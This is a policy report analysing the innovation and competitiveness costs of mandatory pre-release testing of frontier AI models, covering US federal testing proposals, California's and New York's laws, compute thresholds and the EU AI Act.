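# Innovation and International Competitiveness Costs of Mandatory Pre-Release AI Testing

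## How compulsory testing could impose costs

Mandatory pre-release testing requires AI developers to submit their most capable models for examination before the public can use them. China has had such a rule for generative AI since 2023, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). In the United States, a few developers have voluntarily let the government test their models since 2024, and in June 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a law that would make testing compulsory. Opponents argue that such a law would burden startups, slow the spread of useful technology and help China catch up. The size of those costs would depend on details often left out of the public debate, such as whether a developer can keep working while it waits.

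A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and very few companies make one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report in favour of outside audits, defines frontier developers as the companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend an existing model's capabilities. This definition excludes the many firms that only build products on someone else's model. A law needs a threshold that officials can measure, and one common choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggests combining computing power with computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempting smaller developers. Developers above the threshold are called covered developers.

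Pre-release testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, does this work. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that in similar testing, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours.

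A release hold is a period in which a developer may not release a finished model, or may release it only to approved users, while a government reviews it. Testing does not always require a hold, because evaluators can examine a model while its developer is still polishing it, and the test may then add no delay. A developer's voluntary decision to keep a model from the public, as Anthropic made with Mythos after its own tests, is not a release hold.

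### Three arrangements

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised speed to beat China. The companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no authority to delay or block a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of June 2, 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers could give agencies up to 30 days of access before release, but it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ball and Frazier had proposed a shorter window of two or three weeks. They expected developers to agree, partly because no company wants to have skipped testing before a wave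 of cyberattacks, and partly because cooperation might prevent a compulsory regime.

Testing can be compulsory without giving the government power to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

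Some proposals for compulsory testing would let the government block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for such a system, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could stop or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Anthropic (2026) published a fuller framework alongside the essay. A Senate draft bill of September 2026 would also let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

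These categories overlap in practice. A rule with no veto still delays release if the developer must wait for the evaluation to finish, and the delay can last until the deadline. A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory without any change to its text. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the two-or-three-week proposal, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really created an involuntary licensing regime. He cited the restrictions the government placed on two finished models that month.

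### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is the direct expense of testing and paperwork, which includes staff, computing time, outside assessors and lawyers. The developer pays most of it, customers pay some through prices, and taxpayers fund the testing agency. Payroll records, assessors' invoices and surveys of covered developers would show the total. Only the extra spending caused by the rule should count as its cost, because the large developers already test their own models and would continue to without a law.

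Much of this expense is a fixed compliance cost, which is about the same for small and large firms. As a hypothetical example, if testing and paperwork cost each covered developer $2 million a year, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01 percent. If the smaller company would otherwise have kept 10 percent of its revenue as profit, the compliance cost would eliminate that profit.

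In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) bases much of his case on the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the costs of approval far more easily than startups can, which makes licensing a barrier to entry. He does not estimate those costs, and his argument depends on the rule covering small firms. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earns over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spends over 1 billion on AI research and development. For a developer with 500 million dollars in AI revenue, the hypothetical 2 million dollar cost would be 0.4 percent of that revenue. A startup below the thresholds would pay nothing directly, but it could still lose time if a hold delayed the model its product is built on.

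Mandatory testing can also delay a model's release. During the delay, the developer loses sales, customers go without the better model, and the country may lose part of its technology lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of another country's. To measure the delay a rule causes, one would take the time between a model's completion and its release, then subtract the gap that was normal before the rule. Without that subtraction, the estimate would include weeks the developer would have spent on its own checks anyway. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that some Chinese companies waited several months for approval when China's rule was new.

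Uncertainty about whether and when a release will go ahead can be harmful even where the average wait is short. A review that always takes 30 days has the same average as one that takes 10 days two times out of three and 70 days the third time. Under the first, a developer can book a launch, sign customers and promise a date, but under the second it has to plan for 70 days or risk breaking its promises. Ball complained about this kind of uncertainty in the US government's conduct in June 2026, saying that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model released, including, he thought, the administration. Investors bear part of the cost because they must price in the risk that a launch may never come. Business customers do too, because, as Compliance Week warns, they need to consider how fast a model they depend on could disappear. Evidence of these effects would include a wide spread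 of review times, which the average hides, along with postponed investments and buyers' refusal to sign contracts without a fallback supplier.

Finally, a country can lose customers or talent permanently. A buyer who switches to a foreign model during a hold may not come back, and a founder who expects a long fight for approval may set up elsewhere or choose another line of work. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) goes further, claiming that innovation stops or moves abroad once compliance costs exceed development budgets. But the article is about conflicting state laws, and its complaint about contradictory requirements would not apply to a single national test. Sheehan gives a more concrete example from China, where some companies looked at the testing requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. These losses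 hurt the home economy as well as the developer, and they are the hardest to prove because companies also relocate for tax, capital and staff. Convincing evidence would be a change in market share or relocations that begins with the rule and does not appear among similar firms it does not cover.

### When a delay adds up

A 30-day hold can cause a loss of 30 days or much more, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer finishes a new model every 60 days and is 180 days ahead of a rival, which works at the same pace and faces no hold. The government holds each of the developer's models for 30 days.

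Suppose work on the next model continues during the hold. The developer finishes its first model on day 0 and releases it on day 30, finishes the next on day 60 and releases it on day 90, and so on. Each release comes 30 days late, but they remain 60 days apart. The lead in released models falls from 180 days to 150 and stays there.

If the hold also stops work on the next model, the developer releases its first model on day 30 and only then starts the next. It finishes that model on day 90 and releases it on day 120. Each new model therefore takes 90 days instead of 60, and the lead falls by 30 days per generation.

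| Model | Day the rival releases its equal | Developer's release if work continues | Lead | Developer's release if work stops | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 30 | 150 days | 30 | 150 days |
| 2 | 240 | 90 | 150 days | 120 | 120 days |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 150 days | 210 | 90 days |
| 4 | 360 | 210 | 150 days | 300 | 60 days |
| 5 | 420 | 270 | 150 days | 390 | 30 days |
| 6 | 480 | 330 | 150 days | 480 | none |

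The actual effect probably lies somewhere between these two columns. If a share *s* of each hold carries over into the next model's schedule, the lead at the *n*th release is 150 − 30*s*(*n* − 1) days. If *s* is one third, the lead shrinks by 10 days per generation and reaches zero at the sixteenth model, almost three years in. According to Sheehan, an earlier draft of the June order had 90 days where the final text has 30. A 90-day hold here would halve the lead once if work continued during the hold, and would erase it at the second model if work stopped.

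The effect of a rule depends on several features, most of all on what the developer may do with a finished model while waiting to release it. If the rule restricts only public release, researchers can start the next training run and use the new model to help them. That help is now substantial, because AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. A rule that also restricted internal use would directly slow development of the next generation of models.

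Developers improve a model in many small steps after its first release, and a new hold for each update would multiply the delays. OpenAI's blueprint therefore calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs re-evaluation.

Limited capacity at the testing agency can make delays accumulate even if developers never stop working. Suppose CAISI needs 75 days to test each model and can test only one of a developer's models at a time. If the developer finishes a model every 60 days, a queue forms, and each release falls 15 days further behind schedule than the last. A legal deadline of the kind OpenAI wants would cap the delay but reduce safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that, under such a deadline, the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Models it could not test in time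 would be released untested. The commentary also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster than building a private assessment industry from nothing.

Even where the law allows development to continue during testing, a company may also lack the money to continue. A large company can pay for its next training run out of other income, but a smaller one may need revenue from its current model, so delaying sales would also delay development. The same 30-day hold could then delay the large company by one month in total and the smaller one by an additional month with each generation of models.

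### The general case on each side

Critics of compulsory testing doubt that tests can establish safety and fear that requiring approval would harm the market. Lyons argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters across a nearly infinite range of uses, so a certificate gives at most a false sense of security. He adds that approval imposes costs that newcomers, unlike incumbents, cannot bear, and pushes developers to standardise their products. He would rely on companies' own incentives and on lawsuits after harm occurs, and he notes that Anthropic restricted Mythos without any mandate. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warns that a government can extract concessions when developers need its approval to earn revenue, and that China's registration scheme started light but grew into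 a licensing regime. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, warns that required tests would slow American developers relative to foreign ones and could help them thwart open-source competitors. The United States may have little lead to lose. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months when he warned against overregulation.

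The case for mandatory testing starts from the scale of the possible harm. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to strike the right balance. He writes that Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure rules until models such as Mythos made the risks concrete. OpenAI moved the same way, and by September 2026 was calling for mandatory national regulation tied to capability. Sheehan answers the argument about competition with China by pointing out that China largely caught up while imposing far heavier testing than anything under serious consideration in Washington. He does not claim that regulation caused this, and credits capital,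 research talent and computing power with far more influence than policy.

Testing may also bring an economic gain, although both sides tend to treat it as a cost that safety may or may not justify. Sheehan considers checking companies' claims about their models a critical step towards public confidence and adoption. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum essay from May 2023, had already listed easier adoption among the benefits of regulation. This is plausible because a hospital or a bank cannot inspect a frontier model and has little to rely on beyond the seller's word. If an independent test gives cautious buyers better evidence, they may buy sooner. That could speed up diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms, public services and households, enough to recover some of the time lost to a hold. OpenAI's blueprint would make the federal government such a buyer by barring its agencies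 from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

Neither Sheehan nor the forum essay measures the effect. Measuring it would require comparing how quickly cautious buyers adopt tested models and comparable untested ones. The tests also don't match many buyers' worries. CAISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, while a bank choosing a model mostly wants to know whether it will get figures wrong or leak customer data, and a clean result on weapons is little evidence about either.

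## California's bills and the use of compute thresholds

In 2024 California came close to requiring developers to test the most powerful AI models before release. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Because nobody ever had to comply with the bill, there is no record of its costs. The long public debate it prompted about which developers a testing law should cover shaped the laws that California and New York passed in 2025.

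### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI.

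The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, the common practice of training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. A startup that spent $200,000 adapting somebody else's model therefore did not take on a developer's duties.

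Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the fuller copy in AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

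Developers would have assessed the risk themselves, subject to lawsuits by the Attorney General, without having to wait for a state agency to test the model or approve its release. The bill could still have slowed development, because it required the assessment before almost any use of the model, including use inside the company. The only exceptions were for training the model, evaluating it and complying with the law, so a developer could not have used a new model to write the company's code until it had finished the assessment.

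### Objections, amendments and the veto

Some of the loudest opponents were startups and investors, few of whom would have trained a model anywhere near the threshold. Many startups build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Much of the opponents' worry was that a company such as Meta might stop publishing these models if it were held responsible for what others did with them. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, organised a letter in June 2024 arguing that the shutdown duty would in effect prohibit open-source AI, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that August that the bill would also harm university research.

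Legislators changed the bill repeatedly in response. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of how much compute it used. By July, legislators had removed that clause, and a model had to meet the $100 million cost threshold as well as the compute threshold. The April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have widened the crime of perjury and created a Frontier Model Division to receive reports of safety incidents, but legislators dropped both provisions. They gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models instead, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The final shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, which largely addressed the objection about downloaded copies.

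The final version of SB 1047 held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in common law. The AI writer Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for operators of very large computer clusters, the law would not apply to a developer who spent less than $100 million on training, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model that had cost more than $100 million to train. The amendments almost fully addressed the concern about direct costs to startups. They did less to address the fear that large companies would withhold open-weight models. That fear was at least plausible, but because the bill did not become law, there is no way to know how Meta and others would have behaved.

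Business groups welcomed the veto. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put California's place as the industry's hub at tremendous risk. It did not estimate the loss.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave a different reason, which had little to do with the burden on startups. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. An earlier version of the bill had included a clause that would have covered small but capable models, but it was removed during the same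 months in which legislators were trying to reassure startups.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A report he commissioned came out in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December.

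*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares SB 53 and RAISE with SB 1047 and with rules elsewhere. Both laws require a covered developer to publish a safety framework, assess its models for catastrophic risks, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. SB 53 generally allows 15 days for an incident report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while RAISE allows 72 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Neither law includes SB 1047's shutdown duty or requires outside evaluation. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since made third-party evaluation compulsory through SB 315.

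The main duties in California and New York fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. These duties don't cover a startup with less revenue, even if it trains a very large model, or a rich company that trains only small models.

There is little evidence on what compliance costs. In 2025, Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that various bills would require. For the RAISE Act, before its final amendments, they estimated roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $165,000 to $420,000. The higher figure is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, and timesheets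 from the few covered developers would be much better. Still, these low estimates fit with CSIS's observation that the bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does. A law requiring a developer to publish a safety framework adds little expense if the developer already publishes one.

These figures cannot be used to estimate what mandatory pre-release testing would cost, because SB 53 and RAISE require disclosure and neither makes a developer wait for approval. The two are relevant mainly because later testing proposals have adopted their method of deciding who is covered.

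### How to measure training compute

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. A standard language model performs about six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) it reads in training: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how the parameter should change. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

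The other method calculates compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 percent of that in practice. The total is 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^26 operations. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the run costs $144 million.

This example shows why legislators liked compute thresholds. The threshold is a single number, and a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so duties can begin early, as SB 1047's did. Because 10^26 operations cost so much, the threshold was also a rough test of wealth that exempted small firms without having to define them. SB 1047 added the $100 million test as a backstop. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but not the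 dollar ones. Cheaper chips would then have taken some training runs outside the law. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $72 million and would not be covered.

SB 1047's compute threshold is less exact than it appears. The bill counted all operations alike, whatever their numerical precision, but many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same month, and only one would exceed the threshold. Outsiders also have to guess most of the inputs to a compute estimate. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov explained that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, the work of about 50,000 H100 chips. He halved the hardware estimate after Anthropic released new information in December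 2026.

### How many models are above the line

According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. By this count, SB 53 and RAISE would cover two developers, and the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would cover all 18 or so models. The true count could be higher or lower, because developers usually keep their training compute secret and Epoch AI can estimate it only for models with enough public information.

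A fixed compute threshold that covers a handful of models today could cover many more within a few years, including many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also finds that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a much steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

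In December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to doubt the forecast's assumption that developers would keep getting better models largely by using more compute. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and some considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to backslashN, McCandlish also said that the figure includes the later stages of training.

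So a frontier model can fall below the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws. McCandlish likewise said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. The threshold may still cover some important models, because the statement applies only to "most" of the year's models, and Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it.

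### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. It combines results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. It then estimates how much extra compute alone raises that score by comparing models within families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods and data at different scales within each family, so differences in score should mostly reflect compute. The paper attributes any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms.

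In their notation, a model's score is *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They found that *k* averaged 0.168 and that *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The table adds the cost of the training run at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, assuming chips get no better or cheaper.

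| Time from now | Operations for the same capability | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $144 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $24 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.7 million |

The estimate of sixfold a year is very uncertain. Results across the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. At 50-fold, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 2 × 10^24 next year. The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which the researchers did not have the data to check. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an older and much lower estimate. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a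 year. At that rate, a threshold would take more than four years to go out of date by a factor of ten, compared with about 15 months at sixfold a year.

Distillation is another reason the erosion could be fast for some developers. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. A developer that distils can skip some of the work that went into the larger model, and its own training run may look very small.

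If the threshold stays at 10^26, many developers could match the capabilities of today's frontier models within a few years while staying far below it. If the threshold falls along with the compute needed, on the central estimate it would cover runs costing $4 million after two years and less than $1 million after three, which startups and university groups can afford. A threshold relative to the largest training run would avoid covering too many developers, but it would exempt models that match the frontier of two or three years earlier. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous those models still are by then. For example, society might have fixed the software flaws that a 2026 model could exploit but remain just as vulnerable to a biological weapon.

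Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. On the sixfold estimate, a tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains. To account for this, the company's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks the lower threshold goes too far. In an October 2026 post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a draft bill with this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold,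 and argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

Sacks is right that a compute test alone could cover small firms. As the table shows, a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded startup can raise. But his description of the frontier fits poorly with Kaplan's disclosure four days later. His argument about small firms also doesn't apply to the framework that Anthropic published in June, which adds a minimum for AI revenue or research spending. A startup with a $14 million training run would be exempt until it became very large, so the compute test would mostly serve to identify which large firms build powerful models.

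### Company size and measured capability as alternatives

If the money test mostly determines which developers a law covers, the law could drop the compute threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for something like this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, and would attach fewer duties to individual models. They think much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it secures its systems and what it does with models it never releases. A spending trigger also continues to cover the same companies when algorithms improve, since a company that needs less compute per model tends to use the savings to train more or better models.

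Compute thresholds can miss capable models built by small or frugal companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only $6 million on computing for its R1 model, although CSIS notes that the total cost of developing it was probably much higher. To address such cases, a pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the previous 12 months. This would make it harder for a developer with a large programme to avoid coverage because its final training run was cheap, while still exempting small startups. A company that reached the frontier for $10 million in total would also be exempt, as it would under any test of size.

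The other option is to measure what a model can do, which is what the public cares about. An early version of SB 1047 came close to this approach. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of that version describes a "hazardous capability" as one that would make harms such as those from mass-casualty weapons significantly easier to cause, even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

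Finding out whether a model is above a capability threshold requires a test, so developers who turn out to be exempt still pay for one. This hardly matters to a large developer, but the screening test could be most of a small developer's cost of complying. A cheap first screen would help, and developers could skip it for models that are plainly weaker than ones already on the market. Developers can calculate compute before training begins but can't measure capability until they have a model to test, so a capability threshold is a poor trigger for duties such as securing a model during training.

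Choosing the measurement is also difficult. A law that used a single general score, like the one Ho and colleagues built, would be convenient but could miss a model that is mediocre overall and dangerously good at cyberattacks, which is close to Newsom's complaint about specialised models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Separate tests for each danger would solve that problem but cost more. Kaplan discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that laboratories use limits based partly on loss to pace their own work. Loss is useful in research, but it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

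A capability threshold would also cover more developers than one might expect. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 points of each other, while the frontier moved 0.55 points a year. A threshold that the leading developer crossed would therefore have applied to several rivals within about five months. This is good for competition between the large developers, because a rule that reaches them all at nearly the same time gives none of them much of an advantage.

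### Whether firms stop growing to stay exempt

Any threshold creates a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where a company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, including a works council and profit-sharing. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses administrative data on French firms and their patents to study how the threshold affected innovation.

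They found that the share of firms that innovate rises with size but drops sharply just before 50 employees. Because that drop could have had other explanations, they also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Such growth usually leads firms to innovate more, but firms just under the threshold responded much less than others, as one would expect if expanding would subject them to the regulations. Using a model of the whole economy fitted to these patterns, they estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and lowered total innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was in incremental improvements. Firms near the threshold were no less likely to attempt radical inventions, perhaps because a big enough success is worth the extra regulation.

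This is good evidence that a size threshold can discourage firms from growing, and that the effect reaches innovation. How far this applies to AI depends mainly on the burden of crossing the threshold. For a developer with $500 million in revenue and a 10 percent profit margin, the higher estimate for the RAISE Act, $420,000, would be 0.8 percent of profit, or about a third of the burden in France. A company in a fast-growing market seems very unlikely to turn away customers to avoid that. A law that made it wait months for approval of each model could be a much stronger deterrent. Also, very few developers have revenue near $500 million, whereas France has thousands of firms with just under 50 employees.

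Compute thresholds are easier to dodge than employee thresholds. A French firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50 gives up the work the fiftieth would have done. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 gives up very little, especially if it can make up the difference with better algorithms or distillation. Only three models are known to exceed 10^26, and developers are secretive about the rest, so there is too little public data to show whether anyone has done this.

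## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to test their most powerful models before selling them in Europe, but not to wait for approval. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, so if such duties are costly, the costs should be visible in Europe. But most published estimates concern the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

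### Who owes what

The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of such models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

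The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that match the most advanced ones. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

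Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model for free, and they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
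| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which makes it too big for the exemption. A company that fine-tunes it becomes a developer under the Act only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of that compute, which would cost about $18 million at the chip prices used earlier. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

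Unlike California's law, the EU threshold has no revenue test, so a well-funded startup could take on the same basic duties as Google.

### Testing without approval

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the systemic-risk duties. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

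A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Under the Code, it must settle its written safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. Before release, it must also identify the model's risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by release day. The report may come up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version.

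Developers can take all of these steps without waiting for a reply from the AI Office. They can finish the early paperwork during training, so the only delay comes from tests they would otherwise have skipped. They can generally keep using an unreleased model for research, so any delay should not grow with each generation of models.

Updates are more of a problem because a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold, but a company that improves its models every few weeks could end up assessing them almost continuously.

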